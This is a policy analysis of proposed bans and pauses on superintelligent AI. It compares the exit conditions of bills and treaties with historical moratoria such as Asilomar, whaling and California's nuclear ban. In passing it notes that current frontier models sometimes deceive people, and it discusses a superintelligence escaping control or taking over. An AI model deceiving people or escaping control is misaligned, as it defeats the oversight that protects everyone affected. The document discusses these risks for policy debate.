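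Once the pause ended, each developer seeking a charter would bear the burden of proof. If the department ignored an application, the developer still could not proceed. Casar defended mandatory rules by saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reports.

The bill's permanent ban could make its temporary pause last much longer than the sponsors suggest. As Stan describes the text, the bill bans as superintelligence any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The performance threshold is much lower than the Future of Life Institute's, which is "essentially all" tasks. A department that applied the bill's test strictly might have to refuse charters for many systems that few people would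 call superintelligent.

An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the limit even lower, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. On the day the two announced their plans, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the permanent ban in that summary could have covered a product already on sale.

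Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. If the department had to refuse a charter to every system capable of deceiving people, it might never approve a frontier model, because current ones sometimes deceive people. If it only had to watch for such signs, it could approve a model with suitable safeguards.

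Congress would have to repeal the ban on superintelligence itself, because no finding by the department would lift it. At least one supporter seems to consider even this ban open to revision. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

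Neither bill has become law. The Senate referred the data centre bill to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. ABC News considered the superintelligence bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares many of the sponsors' worries, declined to endorse it. The sponsors were still pushing for it on 1 December, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

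### An agreement between rivals

The coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues could hardly lift the halt in an orderly way if either the United States or China objected, whatever voting rule it adopted. If one wanted to resume and the other refused, the first could either wait or leave the agreement and start building.

The two governments would probably read the same safety evidence differently. The country with the better AI industry would gain more from restarting, so the other would have a reason to find the evidence inadequate. A developer might also have to show its safety case to inspectors from a rival power. Scher and colleagues devote much of their proposal to verification because the parties don't trust one another. Verification would help a government check that its rival had stopped training large models, but it would not show whether a new alignment method worked.

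This design has more potential for permanent deadlock than an agency within one country, but a government can withdraw from a treaty, an exit that no domestic company has. A government might also never join. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China, according to Roll Call. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

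In the exchange that Mowshowitz describes, Dean Ball and Sriram Krishnan feared that stopping superintelligence would require a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". A vague exit condition makes this worse, because the organisation can refuse to lift the ban without breaking any rule. A precise condition and a duty to publish reasons would limit its discretion, but it would still need room to respond to evidence that the treaty's drafters did not expect.

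### A ban that ends unless somebody renews it

A ban with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win a majority to renew it each time. It cannot become permanent through neglect, although legislators could make it permanent in practice by renewing it repeatedly.

The disadvantage is that the ban could also lapse through neglect while the danger remained. A legislature might miss the deadline to renew it because of a dispute over something else. Companies could buy chips in advance and start enormous training runs the day after the ban expired. If the feared mistake would be irreversible, campaigners have good reason to prefer a ban that continues when politicians fail to act.

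Legislators could instead set a deadline for ruling on a safety case. If an agency had not ruled within a year, for example, the case could pass to a second panel while the ban stayed in force. The agency could then no longer prevent a decision by ignoring the application, and missing the deadline would not allow an unsafe system to be released. The second panel would still need a workable test and people with the expertise to apply it.

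### How one objector can make a ban permanent

The number of bodies that can block a decision also affects how long a ban lasts. As an illustration, suppose that five bodies must all agree before a ban ends. They might be an American regulator, its Chinese counterpart, a scientific panel, a legislature and the public voting in a referendum. Suppose also that each agrees in any given year with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree in the same year is

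0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

If every body decides afresh each year, the chance that the ban ends within ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.33)^10 ≈ 0.98.

The average wait would be about three years. On these assumptions, five vetoes would delay the end of the ban but would be very unlikely to prevent it.

But institutions do not usually decide afresh each year. Suppose instead that each body has an 80% chance of being willing to agree, and that its view never changes. The chance that all five agree in the first year is still 33%, but it does not rise after ten years or a hundred, because a single permanent objector makes lifting the ban impossible. If views could change only every five years, when new leaders took over, the chance of all five agreeing in at least one of the two rounds in a decade would be about 55%.

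Requiring only four of the five to agree would raise the yearly chance from 33% to 74%, and a single lasting objector could no longer keep the ban in place. If the bodies all followed the same research closely, they would tend to agree in the same years, and the chance of unanimity could rise closer to 80%.

The default matters even more when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose each body is as likely to favour keeping the ban as ending it. If all five must agree to end it, they have a 1 in 32 chance of doing so in any year, and the ban has about a 73% chance of lasting ten years. If the ban instead expires after a year unless all five agree to renew it, the same opinions give it only a 1 in 32 chance of being renewed at the first vote.

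These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones for institutions that don't exist. But they show how a critic and a campaigner can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether a ban would be permanent. The campaigner may assume that every official would respond to new research, while the critic assumes that at least one never would.

### What counts as a scientific consensus

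The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence requires a "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is stricter than a consensus that it *can* be built safely. A researcher might believe that a reliable method exists but doubt that a hurried company would use it properly. To join the consensus, she would have to trust the developers and their regulators as well as the science.

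A survey of experts could measure consensus, but the organisers would first have to choose the experts. People who build AI systems know the technology well but often have a financial interest in the answer. Many safety researchers entered the field because they were already worried. A survey of all scientists would include many people who know little about the subject. Each group could give a different result, so whoever drew up the list would strongly influence when the ban ended.

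The survey would also need two thresholds, one for the acceptable risk and one for the share of experts who must think the risk is below it. Experts disagree widely about the risk. In the findings of the U.S. Senate bill, Sanders quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as giving a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe people out. Tegmark puts the chance of an existential threat at 90 percent, while other researchers consider the danger negligible.

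Even an accurate survey could leave room for argument. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the other 20 put it at 20%. The median estimate is 0.1%, but the 20 higher estimates raise the average to about 4%. A government could truthfully report broad agreement that the risk was low, while its critics could cite an average risk that no nuclear regulator would accept.

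A standing panel on AI could examine the reasons behind these numbers, and explain why the 20 experts were worried and whether new experiments had answered their concerns. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already summarizes published climate research for governments and states how confident it is in each finding. But a panel on superintelligence would have to judge a system before anybody had built it, whereas climate scientists can compare their models with more than a century of temperature records.

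Tegmark thinks people can support a rule before working out such details. According to Mowshowitz, Tegmark pointed out that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice. Both points are reasonable, since a short public statement need not contain a survey method, but a law would have to contain one or name somebody to choose it. The comparison with child labour is also limited, because legislators would need a definition of consensus to know when this ban was over, rather than whom it protected.

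A definition of consensus that let a small minority of experts block the decision would make the ban permanent if that minority never changed their minds. The word "broad" in the Statement suggests that consensus need not be unanimous. A law could, for example, require three-quarters of a panel to accept a safety case and require the panel to answer the dissenters in writing.

### Who speaks for the public

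The Statement's requirement of "strong public buy-in" is equally open to interpretation. An opinion poll would be quick, but its result could depend on the question's wording and that week's news. A referendum would have more authority but would force people to answer yes or no on a technical subject. Elected legislators could vote on the public's behalf, and the test would then be whether they passed a law, as it is under the data centre moratorium.

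It also matters which public has to agree. An American vote would give no say to people in India or Brazil, although a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten them too. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but no institution exists to hold one, and some governments would not let their citizens vote freely. If each of 200 countries had a veto and independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that they would all agree would be only about 13%.

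"Strong" implies more than a bare majority. If it meant 75% support, the 30% of Americans who told pollsters "never" could block the decision by themselves, unless some of them changed their minds.

The data centre bill would require a form of local public buy-in by letting affected communities approve or reject each new data centre. A company rejected by one town could try another, but a developer of superintelligence would have no other public to turn to if the whole country, or the whole world, refused.

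Legislators could read the requirement less strictly and ask for public support once, when they set up the approval system, instead of for each later decision. Voters would choose the rules and the acceptable level of risk through their representatives, and a regulator would apply them. This would give the public real influence without turning every approval into a national campaign. A government could meet this test, though it is weaker than the one many signatories may have in mind.

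### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

The reader who commented under Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology had ever had both scientific consensus and public support. The reader is probably close to right about the history. People adopted the printing press without a vote and drove early cars without waiting for scientists to agree that they were safe. But societies could learn from mistakes with those technologies and add rules later. Campaigners want stricter conditions for superintelligence because they fear a mistake that nobody would survive to correct.

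Campaigners also reply by comparing AI to drugs, which, like aircraft, need approval before sale. In the same exchange, a participant named Simeon argued that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a centralised power. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that any requirement for prior approval amounts to a permanent ban, because drug and aircraft manufacturers know who will judge their evidence and roughly what evidence they need, and they regularly win approval.

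The FDA comparison is a poorer defence of the Statement's wording. FDA staff weigh a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use, sometimes with advice from an outside committee, and they can approve it over the objections of other experts. The agency doesn't need a broad consensus among the world's scientists or a public vote on each drug. If it had to satisfy both of the Statement's conditions every time, some useful but unpopular medicines, perhaps including some vaccines and contraceptives, might never reach the market. The comparison therefore supports an agency that licenses particular systems, as in the Sanders-Casar bill or Aguirre's proposal for an independent authority.

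Drug and aircraft makers can also collect evidence before they receive approval. A company that has permission for a clinical trial can give an unapproved drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds or thousands as it learns more. An aircraft maker can fly a prototype with a test crew. Both can build their product before they face the strictest rules, which apply to selling it or carrying passengers.

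A ban on *developing* superintelligence would prevent this. Ball wrote that he did not understand how existing research could really proceed under the rule "until proven safe". Campaigners can answer that, for systems only slightly beyond the current frontier, a regulator could approve limited training runs, as PauseAI suggests, and demand more evidence before wider use. The Sanders-Casar bill, with reviews before development and before release, could work this way once the pause was over.

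This answer is harder to apply to superintelligence. A failed drug trial can harm the volunteers and a failed test flight can kill the crew, but a superintelligence that escaped during its first trial could harm everybody. A cautious regulator would therefore want strong evidence of safety before allowing the trial that would normally provide it.

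## How earlier conditional moratoria ended

Governments and scientists have imposed conditional bans on other technologies, so there is some evidence on whether such bans tend to become permanent. Barnett used this evidence in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), where he sorted earlier moratoria into those that were soon lifted and those that became lasting bans.

He counted several moratoria as short-lived, including a 1974 moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), a 2014 American pause on gain-of-function research (experiments that could make a germ more dangerous), and the FDA's partial halt to genetic screening in 2013. He counted others as lasting, including the halt to above-ground nuclear tests that began in 1958 and various moratoria on cloning humans and on editing genes that children would inherit. He thought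 it unclear whether anyone would ever lift those, unless they became impossible to enforce.

His examples don't divide so neatly. The DNA moratorium lasted about seven months, but the gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) dates to 2013–2017 the limits on selling genetic tests directly to American consumers, and many people would not call a four-year halt to AI brief. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests was a new agreement, and it still allowed underground tests.

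Barnett described three ways AI could be paused indefinitely. Governments could openly write an indefinite pause into law, extend a pause that was meant to be temporary, or make rules so strict that they worked like a ban. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance, across all three, of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. That estimate includes bans that end after twelve years and bans that lawmakers always meant to last.

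The estimate is therefore of the overall chance of an indefinite pause, which could differ greatly from the chance that a short pause would become permanent. When a reader took Barnett to be calling the second outcome "very likely", he replied that he considered it only "somewhat plausible". Suppose, for illustration, that the overall chance of an indefinite pause is 30%, that a third of this comes from extended temporary pauses, and that governments have a 40% chance of trying a temporary pause. The chance that a temporary pause would become permanent is then 10% divided by 40%, or one in four. Barnett gave no such breakdown, and he presented his range as a personal judgement, not a calculation from past cases.

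### Forces that could prolong an AI pause

Besides the difficulty of proving safety, Barnett's main reason to expect an extension is compute overhang, which would build up during a pause as chips got cheaper and researchers found ways to train models with less computation. Barnett cited an estimate that, in computer vision, the computation needed for a given result halves about every nine months. If that continued through a five-year pause, and the price of computing kept halving every two to three years, the same money would buy about four times as much computing, and a given result would need about a hundredth of the computation. Developers would restart with the equivalent of about 400 times their old resources. After a ten-year pause, the figure would be about 165,000.

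Officials who had hesitated to allow a small step would then have to allow an enormous one. Barnett thought they might extend the pause again or lift it very slowly. Lifting it slowly seems reasonable, since a regulator could raise the limit on training runs in stages, but somebody would have to enforce each new limit for years. Governments could also prevent much of the overhang from building up. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that makes AI more capable without using more computation, and research into new ways of making chips that inspectors could not track. Such a ban would be safer to lift, but it would restrict far more people while it lasted.

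A pause could also attract supporters who don't care about its exit condition. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that a pause could pass Congress only with help from people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and the power of technology companies. Nearly all these causes have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does, so he expects their supporters to win disputes over the details. He worries more about a hasty, badly designed pause than about an endless one. But those details would include the exit condition, and the data centre bill in the Senate already ties the end of its moratorium to jobs and electricity prices.

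Even after a government lifted a ban, companies might not resume the work. Wolajacy feared investors would stay away for good. Leicht makes a milder claim, that if investors "get burnt once, others might pick up the torch". He suspects the new leaders in AI would be harder to regulate and perhaps outside the democratic world. In that case the ban would have changed who built advanced AI but would not have prevented its development.

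Competition between countries makes a pause less likely to last. Barnett compares AI to tax havens, which governments have never managed to abolish because a country that taxes less than the others attracts their capital. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more. One reader of his essay concluded that governments would eventually feel pressed to resume development to keep up. If so, an AI pause is more likely to collapse too early than to last forever.

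### Bostrom's fourteen ways for a pause to go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The last is a "de facto permaban". In several others, AI development moves underground, abroad or into the military, or continues secretly in countries that cheat on a treaty. The public might also decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered, or companies might unite against their critics and sideline safety researchers. He also lists overhang, a recession, and enforcement powers that push society toward totalitarianism.

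One reader replied that most of these items describe a failed pause and so give no reason to reject a successful one, which would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and so prevent an overhang. This fairly answers several items, but it makes the last one, the risk of permanence, worse, because a pause that stopped everything everywhere would be the easiest kind to continue forever. The reader answered that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking, but Bostrom worries that the world might never agree.

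Katja Grace disputes the idea that an early pause would use up the public's patience. She argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP* that a pause now would greatly increase the chance of another one later, and that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes dangerous.

Bostrom thinks the risk of permanence depends partly on who imposes the pause. If the leading company pauses to take extra precautions, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long, especially if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence rather than from officials' technical judgement. An international prohibition is riskier still, because strict enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. By this reasoning, PauseAI and MIRI are asking for the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, and PauseAI is trying to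 get it through a mass movement. Bostrom also considers a rule that permits AI once it meets safety standards. He calls this theoretically better than an outright ban but doubts that anyone could write precise enough criteria.

He would prefer to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, when researchers could study the real system. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that restraint would be least likely then, because human-level AI would be so valuable that companies would lobby hard to continue.

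Bostrom's basic model shows how the best length of a delay depends on the progress of research. Let *p* be the initial probability of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. The delay that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

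or zero if the formula gives a negative number. He sets *m*₀ at 0.025 and *m*₁ at about 0.0007. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105, the best delay is 9.4 years.

Small changes in the assumptions of Bostrom's model can greatly change how long it is best to wait. If safety work removes only 0.1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is best. But if people also value each future year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay is 142 years. Someone who shared most of Bostrom's outlook could therefore support a halt that would outlast everyone now alive.

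Bostrom also models tests that give some information about how dangerous a system is. The best policy then has no fixed launch date, because developers should launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. This favors a conditional pause over one with a deadline. Bostrom adds that such a pause works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision, and past moratoria suggest that they sometimes are.

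### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One type could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The delay was to last until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the moratorium a review date.

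Although the moratorium was voluntary, scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants had agreed to let most of the work proceed with safeguards. It described four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to isolated rooms with air locks, and matched each kind of experiment to a level. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. The participants continued to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs.

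The participants had not shown that the research was safe. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, and even less about whether the new DNA would help them survive. But the 1974 letter had asked scientists to wait until they could either better evaluate the hazard or contain it, so they could restart the work by containing a hazard they still couldn't measure. They planned to begin with strict precautions and adjust them as they learned more. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its own guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared harms did not appear.

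Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists will sometimes agree to prohibit research. It is also the best example of a conditional ban that ended much as its authors had said it would. But the scientists who judged whether the condition had been met wanted to do the research themselves, and they could contain bacteria with methods that microbiologists already understood. Few campaigners against superintelligence would accept such limited evidence as grounds for lifting a ban, and MIRI doubts that anyone could contain a superintelligence at all.

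### Gain-of-function research and genetically modified crops

In October 2014, after safety lapses in government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious among mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause was to last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had led to a new government policy. The heads of funding agencies could make exceptions for urgent work. The government set no deadline, but it could meet the condition itself, without finding that the experiments were safe.

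The government asked a biosecurity advisory board for recommendations, and the NIH commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*. The board recommended lifting the pause once officials had a framework for overseeing the riskiest projects. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the health department followed this advice and lifted the pause in December 2017.

Critics say the new policy restricted very little. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that the review panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It also says that the NIH continued to fund such research in Wuhan during the pause, although the agency has denied that this work met its definition. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding until officials had written a stricter policy, and they missed their deadline. This second pause fits Grace's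 view that one pause makes another more likely. The first pause shows that an exit condition can be too easy to meet, and campaigners should take that risk as seriously as their critics take the risk of a permanent ban.

The European Union also ended a conditional moratorium, although its governments never agreed to do so. In June 1999, five of them said they would block new genetically modified crops until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. Lawmakers adopted the rules in 2003, but the governments remained divided. Scott reported in *No lifting of Euro GM ban, yet* that a committee had split 6–6, with three abstentions, on whether to allow imports of a type of corn that Americans already grew. Because the governments could not decide, the decision passed under EU law to the European Commission, which approved the corn in May 2004. Under a different rule, the moratorium might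 have lasted many more years. European farmers still grow very few such crops, partly because many countries later used a right to prohibit them.

### Heritable gene editing since 2015

The closest precedent for the two conditions in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence concerns heritable gene editing, which alters the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that children would inherit. In December 2015, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired an international summit on gene editing in Washington. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reports that the organisers considered using heritable editing to create children "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about its safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus". They still wanted laboratory research to continue, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing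 in China*. They did not appoint anyone to judge whether that consensus existed.

Expert opinion became more favourable. In 2017 the US national academies recommended permitting trials to prevent severe inherited diseases, under strict oversight. A year later, Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that heritable editing could be acceptable in some circumstances. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* notes that both bodies also wanted extensive public participation. The German Ethics Council noticed that people had begun to phrase the condition differently. They had once called editing impermissible as long as its risks were unknown, but now called it permissible if scientists determined the risks accurately.

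The prohibition has nevertheless lasted. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that the organisers of a third summit, in 2023, still found heritable editing unacceptable because it lacked adequate governance and hadn't been shown to be safe and effective. On this evidence, scientists have not met the first condition, so we don't yet know whether the demand for consensus would block a safe method. But after more than a decade and three summits, nobody has settled how to recognise that consensus.

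Since December 2015, the US Congress has also used its annual spending bills to prevent the FDA from considering applications for trials of heritable editing, which keeps the agency from reviewing evidence of safety. The provision expires each year, like a sunset clause, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it. The expiry date has done little to force a debate because the provision is part of a large bill that legislators have many other reasons to pass.

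### Commercial whaling since 1982

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The rule required a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks by 1990, after which the commission would consider other limits. The rule did not commit the commission to ending the ban if the stocks recovered. Raising a catch limit requires three-quarters of the votes.

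The commission's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could catch without endangering a population. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned in 1993 because the commission kept setting the committee's advice aside. By then, some member countries openly opposed commercial whaling even where stocks were healthy. Governments accepted the method in 1994 but would not use it until they had also agreed on rules for inspecting whaling ships. They never agreed on those rules, and the talks broke down in the 2000s. In 2006 supporters of whaling won a resolution calling the moratorium unnecessary, but they won by a single vote, far short of the three-quarters majority needed to lift it.

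Of these cases, whaling best fits the claim that politics can keep a conditional ban in place. The scientists produced much of what the 1982 rule required, and some whale populations recovered, which made lifting the ban for them less dangerous. The ban stayed because more than a quarter of the voting members wanted it for reasons that no stock assessment could address. The Statement's requirement of strong public buy-in could give opponents of AI a similar veto. Compute overhang could also make an AI ban more dangerous to lift, which was not a problem with whaling.

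Governments that opposed the whaling moratorium could still avoid it. Norway used its right to object and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland followed in 2006, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to hunt in its own waters. Their whaling did not endanger everybody else, but a country that left an AI treaty to build superintelligence might.

### Nuclear power in California and Germany

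California has prohibited new nuclear power plants since 1976. The ban ends when the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level radioactive waste. The commission reported in 1978 that no such technology existed. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting California's economic rationale that a plant with nowhere to send its waste could become very expensive. The ban was still in force in 2025.

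Some supporters of California's moratorium on new nuclear plants probably wanted it to last. Legislators passed it just before a referendum on a much stricter measure, which voters then rejected. SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria*, a guide to proposed restrictions on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, points out that a moratorium may reflect a partly successful attempt at a ban. But the condition concerned a real problem, nuclear waste disposal, which nobody has solved in the United States. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a repository in 1987, and the federal government abandoned the project around 2010 after years of opposition from the state. Finland has built a deep repository, so engineers can evidently make progress, but California's law requires approval from the American government. California's energy commission can recognise when the condition is met but can do almost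 nothing to bring that about.

Barnett used Germany as his example of a temporary pause that became permanent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium, which Barnett says "later became entrenched" in a plan to close every nuclear plant. He leaves out that a 2002 law had already banned new plants and limited how much more electricity the existing ones could generate, so the last would have closed in the early 2020s. In late 2010 Merkel's government extended the existing plants' lives by an average of 12 years, and the 2011 moratorium suspended that extension.

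During those three months, a panel of engineers found the German reactors fairly robust, while an ethics commission recommended closing them all within a decade. Parliament then voted to close them by the end of 2022, near the original date, and the last three shut down in April 2023. Eight older reactors that were offline during the moratorium never restarted, so Barnett is right that the temporary halt became permanent for them. But parliament decided this openly, under a policy that had been law for most of the previous decade. Germany's case shows that a pause can give established opponents an opportunity, and that a reassuring technical review may not stop them. It is poor evidence that a pause becomes permanent on its own.

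### Onshore wind in England, 2015 to 2024

England's restriction on onshore wind farms is a better example of rules so strict that they amount to a ban. In June 2015 the British government told local councils to approve new turbines only in areas that a local plan had marked as suitable, and only if the developer had fully addressed the concerns of affected communities and had their backing. Developers could in theory meet these tests, but in practice a few determined objectors could block a project, and developers almost stopped applying.

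The restriction on wind turbines required local consent, without saying how much opposition was too much. Engineers already understood turbines well, so further research could not have met the condition. The government loosened the wording in 2023, with little effect. A new government scrapped the tests in July 2024, within days of taking office. The restriction had lasted nine years, and it ended because voters changed the government, which is also how they might end a permanent ban.

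### What separated the lifted bans from the lasting ones

| Case | Exit condition | Who judged it | Review date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists in the field | Early 1975 | Mostly lifted after seven months |
| Gain-of-function funding | A new government policy | The US government | None | Lifted after three years |
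| Modified crops in the EU | Labelling and tracing rules | Governments, then the Commission | None | Lifted after five years |
| Heritable gene editing | Safety, effectiveness and societal consensus | Nobody in particular | Later summits | Continues |
| Commercial whaling | None firm; a review of whale stocks | Three-quarters of voting members | 1990 | Continues, with defections |
| New nuclear plants in California | An approved way to dispose of waste | The state energy commission | None | In force in 2025 |
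| German reactors | None; a three-month safety review | Government and parliament | June 2011 | Replaced by a permanent phase-out |
| Onshore wind in England | A suitable site and community backing | Local councils, for each project | None | Removed after nine years |

These outcomes depended less on how strict the safety test was than on whether someone who wanted the moratorium to end had the power to end it. The scientists at Asilomar resumed their work while admitting that they knew little about the hazards, whereas the whaling ban stayed in place even after scientists had developed a careful method for setting catch limits. The biologists at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments, and the American government could write its own policy on viruses. California needed a decision from the federal government, and the whaling countries needed votes from governments that opposed whaling on principle.

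Review dates helped only when people were ready to act on them. The meeting planned for early 1975 ended the DNA moratorium, but the whaling commission's 1990 deadline passed without change because the catch limit stayed at zero unless members voted to raise it.

A treaty based on the 2025 Statement would require a vaguely defined consensus, as the gene-editing summit did, and might have the voting problems of the whaling commission. The temporary pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is more like the gain-of-function pause, since the government could end it by setting up a department and writing rules. An authority that licensed individual systems, as Aguirre proposed, would work as the FDA did in 2017, when it let companies sell genetic tests again after reviewing evidence about particular products. AI companies would also press to end any ban, and they have far more money than whalers or gene-editing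 researchers ever had.

If a legislature forbids something until engineers solve a problem, and they haven't solved it, the ban is working as written, and its length isn't evidence of a disguise. California's law and the halt to heritable editing both fit this description so far, even if some supporters are glad of the delay. Critics have reason to suspect a disguised permanent ban when opponents ask for something else after the stated condition is met, or when the condition is so vague that opponents never have to say what is missing. The whaling ban comes closest to this, although the 1982 rule never committed the commission to lifting it.

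These ten cases, including nuclear testing and the FDA's limits on genetic tests, are a poor basis for a forecast. Five ended, and five lasted or led to a lasting ban. Even in a random sample, that split would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. This sample is not random, because people remember famous moratoria better than those that officials lifted quietly, and Barnett chose his examples to illustrate an argument. The count also changes if one classifies Germany or nuclear testing differently.

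None of the ten moratoria involved a technology whose opponents thought a single failure might kill everyone, or one that could advance as far during the ban as AI could. There is very little experience with halting AI so far. The legal paper *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the "Mythos episode", a halt in June 2026 that ended in stages as evidence came in. It adds that existing provisions for stopping AI systems "almost entirely neglect" how to restart them.

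## Whether naming an exit condition makes a campaign more credible

Campaigners who say how their ban would end generally hope to reassure people who fear a permanent one, but this doesn't always work. Dean Ball found the exit condition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, "until proven safe", more worrying than an outright refusal would have been. In an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Mowshowitz quotes, Ball wrote that he "would have remained silent" if the Statement had only said "we shouldn't do this ever".

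Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had imagined that the authors added the condition as a "conciliatory/compromise/nuance clause" to make the text more appealing to people like Ball. "I guess they were wrong," he wrote. Mowshowitz agreed that most people would read the clause as a concession. He also suspected that Ball was mistaken about himself and would have objected to a plain "never" too, though in different words.

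Mowshowitz may be right, but Ball's preference makes sense. People can take "we should never do this" as a moral conviction without asking how anyone would enforce it. "Not until it is safe" sounds like a rule, and somebody would have to decide which research it covered, judge the evidence and stop anyone who broke it. Ball thought that any practical version of the Statement "would not feel nice to sign". He also described the condition as stricter than it is, since the Statement asks for a scientific consensus and does not mention proof.

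Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, opposed the permanent ban on superintelligence in the bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026. He called the ban too broad and said it was guaranteed to leave the United States behind. But he could see a case for a temporary pause, perhaps for a number of years, until people had much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He suggested that the sponsors borrow Aguirre's wording, which would let developers go ahead after satisfying an independent authority. He liked that this gave companies a high bar "and hence an incentive" to meet it, whereas only an act of Congress could undo the bill's ban.

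Ball and Marcus compared the condition with different alternatives. Ball compared it with a declaration with no legal force, and adding a condition made it look more like a law. Marcus compared it with a proposed law that threatened violators with up to 20 years in prison, and adding a condition made it less final. The conditions also differed, since a single developer could meet Aguirre's but not the Statement's.

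Marcus's response is only weak evidence that an exit condition wins people over. He also complained that the bill was unilateral and paid too little attention to the harm AI already does, among other things, so he might have opposed it even with an exit condition.

Some critics care more about what a pause is for than how it ends. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in support of an immediate pause. Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to ensure that AIs about to start rapidly improving themselves were well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors. A campaign can have a purpose without an exit condition, or the reverse. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter listed work to do during the pause,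 such as writing safety protocols, while its 2025 Statement gives conditions for ending a ban but not what to do in the meantime.

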